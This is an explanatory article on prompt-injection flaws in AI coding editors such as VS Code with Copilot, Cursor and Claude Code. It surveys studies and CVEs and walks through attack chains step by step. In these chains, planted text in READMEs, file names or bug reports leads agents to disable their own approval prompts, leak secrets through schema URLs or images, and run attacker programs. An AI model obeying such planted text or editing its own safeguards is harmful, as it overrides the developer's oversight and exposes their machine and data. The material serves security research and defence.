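# Security flaws in AI-powered code editors: prompt injection, editor features and rules files

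## What is an AI-powered code editor, and how can text in a project give it orders?

An AI-powered code editor, or AI IDE (integrated development environment), is a program for writing software in which a language model can read files, edit them and run commands. Some AI IDEs, such as Cursor, are complete products. Others are existing editors with an assistant added as an extension, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) with GitHub Copilot. The base IDE is the underlying editor with the features it had before AI, which include running tests, starting build tasks and applying each project's settings. A coding agent is the model plus the program that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also run on the command line.

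*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides these tools into three generations: assistants that suggested code as a developer typed, from 2020; chat assistants that wrote code in conversation, from 2022; and agents that carry out tasks with access to the file system, the command line and the web, since 2024. With the first two generations, a developer normally had to accept a suggestion or paste an answer before anything ran, but an agent's output can become an action directly.

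Strangers write much of the text in a software project, and an agent reads that text while it works. Prompt injection means planting text that a model treats as instructions. In August 2026, it topped the list of language-model risks that practitioners compile for OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, for the third year running. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low.

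A developer might find an unfamiliar project online and clone its repository, which copies the project's files and their history to her machine. The folder holds source code, a README that describes the project, a rules file with standing instructions for coding agents, and a settings folder for the editor. She opens the folder in an AI IDE and asks the agent, in one sentence, to set the project up. People she has never met wrote everything in the folder.

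### The agent loop

A language model by itself can only generate text. VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* defines a tool as a capability that lets an agent gather information or take an action, and a tool call as the use of one with particular inputs. The model never touches the disk. It produces a structured request, and the agent program decides whether to carry it out. A task then runs like this:

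1. The developer types a request.
2. The agent program assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, VS Code collects relevant files from the open project, adds information about the user and the files in use, and appends the definitions of all available tools.
3. The model answers with text or with a tool call, for instance a request to read the README.
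4. The agent program runs the tool, in some cases after asking the developer.
5. The agent program adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses the next action. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no further tool call.

In VS Code's *Understand AI agents*, the developer's review comes after the last step. Until then, the agent uses each result to choose its next step, and it could not set up a project without taking direction from what it reads. In the example, the README lists a package to install, the installation fails, the error message names a configuration file, and the model requests to read that file too.

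The developer's prompt is a very small part of what the model receives. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its main model. In the latest release of every agent, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the characters. The prompt was only 21 characters long, which exaggerates the imbalance a little, but the working folder was also empty, so no project files or rules files added to the total. Claude Code's request was 74,078 characters long, and the definitions of its 20 tools accounted for 57,346 of them. Besides technical fields, those definitions contain prose, including instructions on how the model should behave.

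### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The agent program labels each part of a request with a role: system for the application's own instructions, user for what the developer typed, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of tool calls. When GitHub's tester inspected the traffic from VS Code, these parts were in separate fields. The service that runs the model then combined them into a single text prompt. The labels can be wrong even before this step. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text into user messages, and sometimes inserted an assistant reply that the model had never written.

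SQL injection is a related problem in older software. An attacker types something into a web form, and a database executes it as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database engine cannot treat the data as a command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the flaw in language models similar, because instructions and data do not reach the model through separate channels. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently by design, whereas a language model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token, or fragment of text.

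Model developers try to compensate for this by training models to rank the roles, with system text above user text and user text above tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models distinguish the roles reliably enough to support that ranking. They wrapped identical passages in each of the role labels and trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its label. In three of the models, style outweighed the label, and the classifiers gave user-style text labelled as tool output a 79% to 88% probability of being user text.

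Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data and grouped them by how strongly the classifiers registered confusion. The attack success rate (the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal) rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment with a different kind of planted text suggests that confusion helps cause the attacks to succeed. Rewording that text to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

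Models do not obey every instruction they read. In May 2025, GitHub's tester noticed that models often did not follow planted instructions straight away, though GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all strong models at the time, could each be misled. Training gives models a tendency to separate instructions from other text, but an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

Researchers differ on whether the tendency can be turned into a guarantee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary. It suggests stronger candidates, such as context regions with fixed types or an external program that decides which content may authorise an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws a comparison with computer memory, where a system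 can make each region either writable or executable so that incoming data cannot run as code. It presents the same separation for language models as a research problem, adding "if attainable". David C doubts that there will ever be a complete fix and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

The setup task shows why even the goal is hard to state. The installation steps in a README are data, since a stranger wrote them, but they are also instructions that the developer wants the agent to follow. An agent that had to ignore every instruction in a file would be useless for this task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a workable policy has to identify the instructions within the data and then decide which ones the agent should follow.

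### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's main user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in material the model will process, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

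Direct injection matters little in a code editor on the developer's own machine, because the developer can already run commands there. Indirect injection can come from many sources. Maloyan and Namiot list rules files, code comments, READMEs, the manifest files that name a project's dependencies, bug reports, proposed code changes and web documentation. An attacker only needs to get text into one of these places and wait for an agent to read it.

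### Three kinds of project file

The agent program gives the model source code and READMEs as information, either by attaching them to a request or by fetching them when the model's output calls for them. An order hidden in a code comment takes effect only if the model wrongly treats it as an instruction to follow.

A rules file contains standing instructions, which the agent program loads without a request from the model. GitHub's *Copilot customization cheat sheet* describes such instructions as "always-on context" that applies automatically to every interaction within its scope. *Instructions*, from the documentation for the editor Zed, uses the same phrase. Zed checks a fixed list of file names in order and loads the first project file that matches. In VS Code, the file used depends on the agent. Its documentation lists AGENTS.md or a Copilot-specific file for Copilot, CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's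 agent and AGENTS.md for Codex. Some rules files apply only while the agent works on files whose names match a pattern.

A rules file is meant to instruct the model, so the model is right to treat its text as instructions. The risk is that the wrong person wrote them. The model still has to interpret the text, and VS Code's documentation warns that instructions guide the model without guaranteeing compliance and do not replace security controls. An agent may therefore delete files despite a rule that forbids it, and may also fail to follow a malicious rule.

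A settings file works differently because the editor or agent program applies its values directly, without a model interpreting them first. A value can turn on a feature, define a task or name a program to start, and no model can reject it. In the example, the model can ignore a README sentence that recommends a certain setting, but the program applies that setting if it is in the settings folder.

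The boundary between these files is weaker than it looks, because an agent can write files and the base IDE reacts when files change. VS Code shows the developer each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but GitHub explains that the agent has already saved the edit to disk by then. Any program that watches the file can pick up the new contents at once. VS Code reloads its main settings file and its list of tool servers after every change, whether the developer made it or a model made it after reading a stranger's README.

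### The machinery around the model

An MCP server is a program or service that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The agent might use one to read bug reports or query a database. A settings file can name an MCP server and give the command that starts it. A hook is a command that the agent program runs automatically when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session.

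An approval prompt is a dialog in which the developer must allow a single action before it runs. With auto-approval, the action runs without the dialog. A file is sensitive only if the editor or its user has set it to require explicit confirmation before the agent changes it. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the editor may auto-approve file edits, so developers have to configure protection for any edits they want to confirm first.

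A workspace is the folder, or set of folders, open in the editor. Workspace trust applies to a whole project, and the developer decides once per folder whether its settings, tasks and agents may run. According to VS Code's documentation, an untrusted workspace runs in a restricted mode that also disables agents. An organisation imposes managed settings centrally, so neither a project nor a user can override them.

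A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses that a process can reach. VS Code distinguishes it from approval, which determines whether an action may run without asking the user.

### Where outside text enters the setup task

The table shows, in order, the steps a developer's request goes through in an editor that has all of these features.

| Moment | Outside text that enters | What a program does with it |
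|---|---|---|
| The developer opens the folder and trusts it | The values in the settings folder | The base IDE and the agent program apply them, and may start tasks, MCP servers or hooks that they define |
| She asks the agent to set the project up | The rules file, and any project files that the editor attaches | The agent program places them in the context beside her request |
| The model asks for the README | The README | The agent program reads the file, often without an approval prompt, and returns its text to the model |
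| The model asks to run an installation command | The command, if the model took it from the README, and later the command's output | The agent program runs the command after approval or under auto-approval, then returns the output to the model |
| The model asks to fetch a web page or a bug report | Text from outside the repository | The agent program or an MCP server fetches it, and the agent program adds it to the conversation |
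| The model asks to edit a file | New text, shaped by everything the model has read | The agent program saves the edit, and the base IDE reloads the file if it holds settings |

The first row does not involve the model. Anything the settings folder starts at that moment runs before the developer types anything. In VS Code, she cannot have the agent inspect the project before she decides whether to trust it, because the agent does not run in untrusted folders. Once she trusts the folder, the rules file and the README can both reach the model before an approval prompt appears.

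## Who is the attacker, and what is the attacker assumed to control?

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker can change and which protections should hold. Several attackers could target the developer who asked her agent to set up a stranger's project. The repository's publisher wrote all of it, including the settings folder. The maintainer of one dependency controls only the files that the dependency brings in. Almost anyone can file a bug report, but its text matters only if the agent fetches it.

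Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can do. A content injector can only plant text where an agent may read it. A tool publisher can also release MCP servers and extensions, and a network attacker can redirect or intercept traffic as well. At every level, they assume the attacker cannot edit the agent's system prompt, tap the channel between the developer and the agent, or reach the developer's machine except through the agent. They list four boundaries that should hold: between the user's instructions and outside content, between the agent and its tools, between one tool and another, and between past and present sessions. They list no boundary between the agent and the editor it runs in.

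### Adding the base IDE to the threat model

The security researcher Ari Marzouk thinks the whole industry makes this omission. He spent six months in 2025 looking for flaws in AI IDEs and found more than 30, which he named IDEsaster. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on them that December, 24 had a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Junie.

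According to Marzouk, the older threat model for these products covered three things: planted text that can mislead the model, tools that can contain bugs or have more access than they should, and agent settings that can weaken the agent's own protections, for instance by turning off approval prompts. It left out the base IDE. Marzouk told The Hacker News that AI IDEs "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". In his view, they treat the IDE's features as safe because they have been there for years.

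His revised model adds the base IDE as a fourth component. The IDE's older features can be a security risk even if they contain no bugs. Their designers could assume that any change to a settings file came from the developer, but that assumption is no longer safe once an agent can edit the file too.

### Four chains from planted text to damage

Marzouk describes four chains, all of which begin with prompt injection. They differ in what the attacker uses next.

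In the shortest attack chain, the planted text leads the model to call a tool with a bug, and the tool does the damage. For example, one product checked commands against a list of permitted names but accepted any line that contained one, so a forbidden command could run if a permitted name appeared anywhere in the same line.

Another chain changes the agent's settings using tools that work as designed. The file-editing tool edits a workspace file that contains the setting for approval prompts. The edit turns the prompts off, so the agent program runs the next command without the user's approval.

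A vendor can try to prevent this by keeping the agent's settings out of the editing tool's reach. The attacker then needs a vulnerable tool to reach those settings, which gives a third chain. *GhostApproval* (July 2026), a study of six AI coding assistants by the cloud security company Wiz, gives an example using symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. In one test, a file that looked like ordinary project settings was a link to Claude Code's own settings file. A tool that checks only the visible name treats the edit as a harmless change inside the project.

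In the remaining chain, the injection causes the agent to use its tools to write a file that a feature of the base IDE then acts on, for instance by starting a program that the file names. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the tools or the agent's settings.

Only this chain works against every product built on the same editor, because it uses features of the base IDE that those products share. Cursor is built on VS Code and GitHub Copilot runs inside it, so both come with VS Code's settings and everything those settings can start. Each vendor writes its own tools and chooses its own agent settings, so a value that disables approval in one product may have no effect in another, and a vendor that fixes its command check closes that hole. For this chain, the attacker only needs the agent to be able to write a file in the workspace, which is a basic function of a coding agent.

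A chain that depends on a VS Code feature won't necessarily work in Zed or a JetBrains editor, so the attacker needs a separate chain for each family of editors. An agent program that asks for confirmation before changing the relevant files also interrupts the chain. Such protection was evidently rare or incomplete at the time of Marzouk's research, since he reported that "multiple universal attack chains" had worked against every AI IDE he tested.

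### The Takedown study

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a South Korean research university, examined eight widely used coding agents. Four were VS Code extensions and four came with their own editors. The researchers labelled the agents A1 to A8 instead of naming them because they were still reporting flaws to the vendors.

The researchers placed a proxy between each agent and its model to read the traffic. They prompted each agent to use each of its tools and watched which files and settings changed. They also read the source code where it was public and reverse-engineered other agents. Parts of A4 and A5 run on the vendors' servers, so the researchers could only observe how those parts behaved.

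Lee and colleagues assume two kinds of attacker, both of whom want to run commands on the user's machine or steal data from it. One is inside the workspace and can access the project's files but nothing else on the machine. The other is outside the machine and has to wait for the user or the agent to fetch something the attacker controls, such as a web page. The researchers describe an attacker who controls the whole workspace as relatively strong, since a malicious project can be dangerous even in an editor without AI, and they include this case to see the worst that can happen. They also consider a legitimate project with one malicious dependency.

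The table shows where each attacker's text can enter. In the last two rows, the attacker publishes a tool that the user then installs or connects.

| Entry point | Attacker | Agents exposed | What the user does or sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file | Inside the workspace | All eight | Only A1 notifies the user |
| Memory file, in which the agent keeps notes between sessions | Inside the workspace | A7 | The user has to act first and sees a notice |
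| Contents of a project file | Inside the workspace, or a dependency | All eight | A1, A2 and A4 include any file the user views; the others include it after a read that needs approval |
| Names of files and folders | Inside the workspace, or a dependency | All eight | A1, A3 and A8 always include a listing; the others include one after a further tool call |
| Web pages and search results | Outside the machine | All except A6 | The user sees a notice |
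| Bug reports and proposed changes, through built-in Git tools | Outside the machine | A1 and A2 | The user sees a notice |
| Descriptions of an MCP server's tools | Tool publisher | All eight | No notice once the server is connected |
| Descriptions of an extension's tools | Tool publisher | A1 | No notice once the extension is installed |

File names are the least obvious entry point. A1, A3 and A8 send the model a list of the files in every subfolder, so an instruction hidden in a single file name in a dependency reaches the model as soon as the user asks for anything, even if nobody opens the file. Lee and colleagues classify injection through rules files and tool descriptions as direct, because that text arrives as part of the agent's instructions. Under NIST's definition, the injection would still be indirect if a third party wrote the text.

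Once the planted text reaches the model, the agent program's rules determine how far the attack can go. A7 ran commands without approval by default. A3 let the model decide whether a command needed approval, and planted text could influence that decision. A2, A4 and A7 read files outside the workspace without asking, and A4 also wrote to them. Every agent with file tools except A8 mishandled symbolic links that led out of the workspace. A1 let other extensions decide whether their tools needed approval, and seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered such tools did not require approval.

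The study lists 15 security issues. Five are command-parsing errors, in which the agent program checks one command on a line but misses whatever else the line contains. Three concern approval and three concern file access. Two let the model call tools that the user had disabled. The last two are A4's faulty list check, described earlier, and a diagram feature in A2 that could leak data. Two of the 15 had been fixed and given CVE identifiers. The study's table marks three as duplicates, although its text counts two.

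The list omits some of what the researchers found because they left out behaviour that vendors described as intended. A7 is not on the list, even though it runs commands without approval by default.

By combining such weaknesses, Lee and colleagues ran commands of their choice in five of the eight agents. In four, they could also steal files from anywhere on the machine. The agents had their default settings, and nobody approved the harmful actions. The study describes three of these attacks in detail:

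- In A1, the user fetches a web page that contains planted instructions. The agent edits a settings file in the workspace, which turns off approval, and then runs the attacker's command.
- In A3, the instructions are in a file name inside a dependency. They reach the model with the folder listing and lead it to mark the attacker's command as not needing approval.
- In A2, the user retrieves a list of bug reports, one of which contains the instructions. The agent reads a secret from a file outside the workspace and draws a diagram that includes an image from the attacker's server. The request for the image carries the secret with it.

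The A1 attack is a clear case of tools that have no flaws of their own changing the agent's settings. A3 exploits a weakness in how the agent program handles approval. None of the three attacks needs a feature of the base IDE, which supports Marzouk's view that the older threat model was incomplete rather than wrong.

Lee and colleagues say these attacks need no user interaction or approval, which is a little too strong. The user still has to ask for the page or the bug reports, and A1's built-in tool for fetching pages always requires approval. But the user never approves the change of settings, the command or the theft. According to the researchers, many findings fell outside the vendors' security requirements because the user triggers the attack. They reply that searching the web and cloning a repository are ordinary things for developers to do.

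### What the main studies assume

Other studies of coding agents assume different attackers. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests Cursor and GitHub Copilot with instructions planted in rules files of the kind that developers copy from the internet. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) studies how a repository's structure and the position of the planted text affect an attack. *TrustFall* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, covers MCP servers defined in a project's own files. The table compares their assumptions with those of the KAIST and Wiz researchers.

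| Study | What the attacker can write | Has the developer trusted the project? | Are commands auto-approved? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Files in the workspace, or outside content that the user or agent fetches | The project is already in use | Each agent's default, which is usually no | A chosen command runs, or files from anywhere on the machine leak, without approval |
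| Liu and colleagues | Outside material that the developer imports; in the tests, rules files | She has imported the file into her workspace | Yes, all of them | The agent runs the target command, even if only in part |
| Day and colleagues | Any file in the repository, including its name | Yes, before the test begins | Some tool calls need no confirmation | A planted script runs and its output proves it |
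| Adversa AI | The whole repository, including settings files | She accepts the trust prompt, and this triggers the attack | Irrelevant, because the model makes no tool call | The attacker's program starts with the user's full privileges |
| Wiz | The whole repository, including symbolic links | Yes | No, but some products write the file before the user can decide | The agent reads or changes a file outside the workspace |

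These assumptions determine what a developer can conclude from each result. Liu and colleagues turned on auto-approval because they consider it common practice and because they wanted to automate a large number of tests. With every command approved in advance, only the model's refusal could stop an attack. Their success rates therefore measure how often an agent follows a poisoned rules file, and give little evidence about whether an approval prompt would have stopped the attack.

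Their definition of success is also broad. A run counts if the agent's commands match at least a fifth of the expected command's terms, or any part of it that isn't routine setup. This could have inflated the results with half-finished attacks, but when two of the researchers checked a sample of 339 results by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

Day and colleagues use a stricter test. Their planted script prints two unique markers, and a run succeeds only if both appear in the output. But they count every session, including those in which the agent never opens the planted file. They express the attack success rate (ASR) as a product:

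ASR = R × C

R, or reachability, is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file. C, or compliance, is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the script. For a rules file, R is always 1, because the agent program loads the file automatically. Suppose C is 40%, whichever file holds the planted text. An attacker who controls the rules file succeeds in 40% of sessions. An attacker who controls only a source file that the agent opens in half of its sessions succeeds in 20%, even though the model is just as easy to mislead.

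Adversa AI and Wiz demonstrate attacks on particular products but do not measure success rates. A success rate would mean little for Adversa AI's attack, because the agent program starts the server directly and the attack does not depend on how a model responds.

### How one changed assumption turns a flaw into expected behaviour

Suppose the settings folder in a project the developer has cloned defines an MCP server, and the command to start that server launches the attacker's program. If the agent program starts the server before she answers the trust prompt, this is a vulnerability. Claude Code had this flaw (CVE-2025-59536), which Anthropic fixed in October 2025. If the server starts immediately after she accepts the prompt, Anthropic regards it as intended behaviour, because she has agreed to the project's whole configuration. The file, the program and the possible damage are the same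 in both cases, so the classification depends only on whether she has accepted the prompt.

The attack may also work without a key press. Many teams run coding agents on build servers, which test proposed changes automatically. When Claude Code runs there without a user, no trust prompt appears, and Adversa AI showed that a proposed change can add the definition of a server that then starts automatically. If the behaviour is acceptable because someone trusted the folder, it is hard to say who did so here.

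It also matters who wrote the file. Suppose instead that the project belongs to the developer's own company, so she is right to trust it, and the attacker can only file a bug report. She asks the agent to fix the bug, and text planted in the report leads it to write a settings file that turns off approval. That file could be identical to one already in a hostile repository when she cloned it. For the hostile repository, a vendor can argue that her decision to trust the folder covered the file. That argument fails for her company's project, because the file did not exist when she made the decision. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot, which received a CVE identifier because text hidden in source files could turn on auto-approval.

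Auto-approval also affects whether an attack reveals a flaw in the editor. If the developer has allowed every command to run and a poisoned rules file leads the agent to run a harmful one, the approval system has worked as she configured it. The failure is in the model's response to the text and in her choice of setting. If she has left approval on and the command runs anyway, the editor has failed to enforce her setting. This distinction is the main objection to treating the 2025 results of Liu and colleagues as evidence of flaws in the editors. Their 2026 article partly answers it by listing disclosed flaws that needed no auto-approval, including one in Claude Code that allowed code to run before the developer had typed a prompt or seen a trust dialog.

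Vendors may disagree about whether an attack counts as a vulnerability when the developer has trusted the project and approved the action herself. In Wiz's attack, the README tells her to update a settings file that is really a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on her machine. The approval prompt shows only the harmless name, and she accepts. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed this as a vulnerability, while Anthropic initially replied that it was outside its threat model because she had trusted the folder and confirmed the edit. Wiz counters that she could not have given informed consent because the prompt did not show which file would really be changed.

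## How do ordinary editor features become means of data theft and code execution?

In Wiz's attack, the developer saw an approval prompt, but it named the wrong file. Planted text can also remove the prompt altogether. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to do this in GitHub Copilot in June 2025, and he describes it in *GitHub Copilot* on his site, Embrace The Red.

### How an agent can turn off its own approval prompts

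Copilot's agent could create and edit files in the workspace without approval, so Rehberger looked for VS Code features that a settings file inside the project could control. He found a setting that turned off every confirmation in the agent's chat. The setting was experimental, but it also worked in the standard version of the editor.

The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker planted instructions in material that Copilot would read, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report.
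2. The model requested an edit to the project's settings file that turned on auto-approval. If the project had no such file, the editing tool created one.
3. VS Code applied the new value immediately.
4. The model requested a command, and the agent program ran it without asking.

Rehberger's command only opened the calculator, but an attacker could have used the same steps to install malware. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. He also tried hiding the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times, but models often refused, and VS Code typically shows a warning about such characters.

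The agent program treated commands as dangerous and edits to files in the workspace as safe. But one of those files controlled whether commands needed approval, so permission to edit files amounted to permission to run commands.

Besides the approval setting, Embrace The Red mentions that an attack could use the file that defines a project's tasks or add a malicious MCP server. Developers often use several agents in one project, and these agents keep their settings in the same folder, so one agent could add a command to the list of those another agent can run without approval. A vendor that protected only its own product's settings would not prevent this.

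GitHub's tester had found a similar attack in May 2025. He planted instructions in a bug report and asked Copilot about the report. Copilot rewrote his personal VS Code settings, which were outside the workspace, so that the entry for an MCP server launched the calculator instead. VS Code reloaded the entry, and the calculator opened before he could review the edit.

Microsoft fixed Rehberger's flaw in August 2025 and had no record of anyone exploiting it. Other products still allow agents to change their own settings. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) described a planted rules file that led OpenAI's Codex to change settings for the whole computer, so that every later session ran the attacker's command.

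### Which CVE number covers which flaw?

Rehberger's attack is widely known as CVE-2025-53773, but sources apply this number to different products and settings. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code. Persistent Security, a security company that also reported the flaw, names VS Code, Visual Studio, Copilot and GitLab Duo in its *Part III*. The Hacker News uses the number for an IDEsaster attack that changes another setting instead of the approval setting.

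Microsoft's official entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), is narrower than any of these accounts. It lists one affected product, Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, with a fix in 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a separate program from VS Code. The entry classifies the flaw as command injection and credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, and Marzouk (spelled "Marzuk"). The public CVE record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), still listed only Visual Studio after an update in February 2026.

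In VS Code, the flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-64660. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) covers versions before 1.106.2 and classifies the flaw as improper access control. An attacker puts a malicious file in a repository, and the user trusts it and asks Copilot for help. The advisory credits Marzouk and two others. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a social media post whose writer claims to have bypassed CVE-2025-53773 and says the bypass was fixed under CVE-2025-64660. Marzouk almost certainly wrote the post, since it also advertises IDEsaster.

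Another VS Code flaw from November 2025, CVE-2025-62453, stems from improper validation of AI output and affects versions before 1.105.0, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

CVE-2025-53773 therefore refers to the August fix in Visual Studio, and CVE-2025-64660 refers to the November fix in VS Code. Microsoft's advisories don't specify which setting the attacker changes. Rehberger and Marzouk may have reported different uses of the same settings file, and Microsoft may have grouped them under one number, which would explain why accounts of CVE-2025-53773 describe different attacks. Rehberger says that the August release fixed his attack, although the official entry for CVE-2025-53773 lists no VS Code version.

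Microsoft rates the severity of CVE-2025-64660 at 8.0 out of 10, while Intruder's page lists it at 5.7 and describes the flaw as a way to bypass a security feature. Intruder's page probably shows Microsoft's earlier assessment, because Microsoft changed the scores on 25 November 2025, when it also corrected the stated impact to remote code execution. "Remote" refers to the attacker's location, and the code runs on the developer's machine.

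### What IDEsaster found

An attacker doesn't need to turn off the agent's approval prompts if another program can do the damage, as the base IDE does in the IDEsaster attacks. The Hacker News describes three of the attacks that Marzouk published in December 2025, each of which uses a different editor feature.

#### A data file that makes the editor contact the attacker

Many projects store their configuration in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A schema is a separate file that lists the fields a JSON file may contain. Editors use it to flag mistakes and suggest completions. If a JSON file includes a web address for its schema, the editor downloads the schema from there.

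The planted text first leads the agent to read a file that contains a secret, such as an access key. The agent then writes a JSON file in the workspace, with a schema address that points to the attacker's server and ends with the secret. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the secret to the attacker's server, even if no schema exists at that address.

The developer sees no approval prompt for the download because those prompts apply to the model's tool calls, and its only tool calls here are reading a file and writing one. In some products, the agent could read the secret with its ordinary file-reading tool, but in others Marzouk had to exploit a bug in a search tool.

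GitHub's tester had stolen an access token from Copilot's own configuration in two simpler ways, both of which also relied on features built for another purpose:

- Copilot's tool for fetching web pages skipped confirmation for addresses on VS Code's list of trusted domains, which VS Code kept for a different feature. It also checked addresses by matching text patterns, so an attacker's address could pass if it contained a trusted name in the wrong place.
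- The Simple Browser, a VS Code feature for previewing local websites, could also open outside addresses. The agent could send the token by opening an address that contained it.

VS Code now asks the user before either tool opens a new address. This works because the token leaves the machine through a tool call, which the agent program can stop. This confirmation would not stop the schema attack, because the editor sends that request itself rather than through a tool call. To stop the schema attack, a vendor has to change how the editor downloads schemas, prevent the agent from reading the secret, or check what the agent writes.

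#### A setting that names a program to run

Editors run other programs to do some of their work. VS Code, for example, has a setting for the location of the PHP interpreter, which it runs to check PHP code for errors. JetBrains editors have a similar setting for Git, the program that records a project's history.

In this attack, the agent changes the path to point to a file containing the attacker's code. The next time the editor tries to run PHP or Git, it runs that file instead. An attacker who wrote the whole repository can include the malicious file in it. An attacker who can only file a bug report must also get the agent to create the file, which adds a step the model might refuse.

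The developer does not approve the edit or the program's launch. By default, the products let the agent write inside the workspace without asking, and the editor launches the program as a routine operation. The Hacker News notes that the attack doesn't require the developer to reopen the project.

Cursor asked for approval before the agent changed an existing dotfile, a file whose name starts with a dot and which usually holds configuration. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), it did not ask before the agent created a new one. If a project had no editor settings yet, the agent could therefore create them with the attacker's path in place, which let the attacker run code. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) describes the same gap for the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers, where it also let an attacker run code. Cursor fixed both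 flaws in version 1.3.9.

#### A workspace file that changes what counts as the project

VS Code can open several folders as one workspace. A workspace file lists those folders and holds settings that apply to all of them. The file can have any name that ends in the right extension.

An agent that can edit this file can run the program-path attack without touching the usual settings file, so a safeguard that protects only the usual file won't stop it. This is probably how Marzouk bypassed Microsoft's August fix, since The Hacker News lists CVE-2025-64660 under this attack.

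The file also lists the folders that make up the workspace, and the approval rules depend on that list. Many agent programs allow edits inside the workspace but ask the user before making edits outside it. If the agent adds a folder from elsewhere on the disk to the list, that folder becomes part of the workspace, and the agent can then edit its files without asking.

The attack works only if the developer has opened the project through a workspace file. Many projects have just one folder and don't need a workspace file, so fewer developers are exposed to this attack than to the program-path attack.

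#### Which vendors responded, and how

The table combines the product list in The Hacker News with the fixed versions in the official entries. A dash means The Hacker News does not list the product for that attack. A CVE number identifies a catalogued flaw, which may not have been fixed.

| Product | Schema download | Program path | Workspace file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130, fixed in 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-61590 |
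| GitHub Copilot | No CVE number | CVE-2025-53773, fixed in Visual Studio 17.14.12 | CVE-2025-64660, fixed in VS Code 1.106.2 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012 | – |
| Kiro | No CVE number | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

Anthropic's warning doesn't prevent the attack and leaves it to developers to avoid risky projects. Anthropic may have had fewer options than the other vendors, because Claude Code can run on the command line alongside any editor. The feature that downloads the schema or starts the program may therefore belong to another company's product.

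The table contains ten CVE numbers for three attacks, so Marzouk's total of 24 reflects how many products were affected more than how many different weaknesses he found. His results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. Each attack needs a model that follows the planted text, and a model that usually resists it would still count as affected.

### Browsers inside AI IDEs

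The IDEsaster attacks used editor features that worked as they had before AI. Vendors have also added or changed features to help the agent. Many AI coding tools now have a built-in browser, which the agent uses to preview a web app, read documentation or click through an interface (Cornelißen, 2026, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*).

An agent with a browser can leak data even when the browser has no flaw. The Hacker News describes an attack on Google's Antigravity editor in which a poisoned web page led the model to collect credentials and send them out by visiting a malicious site. By contrast, the flaws that Forever Security published on 29 October 2026 break the separation between a web page and the computer. The company calls this pattern EMBRACE.

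Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* sets out three rules that ordinary browsers enforce. A web page cannot run commands on the computer. A local file open in the browser cannot read the user's other files. Only the browser decides what appears in the address bar. Vendors had relaxed restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview local projects or read open tabs, and Forever found that one of the rules failed in each of five products.

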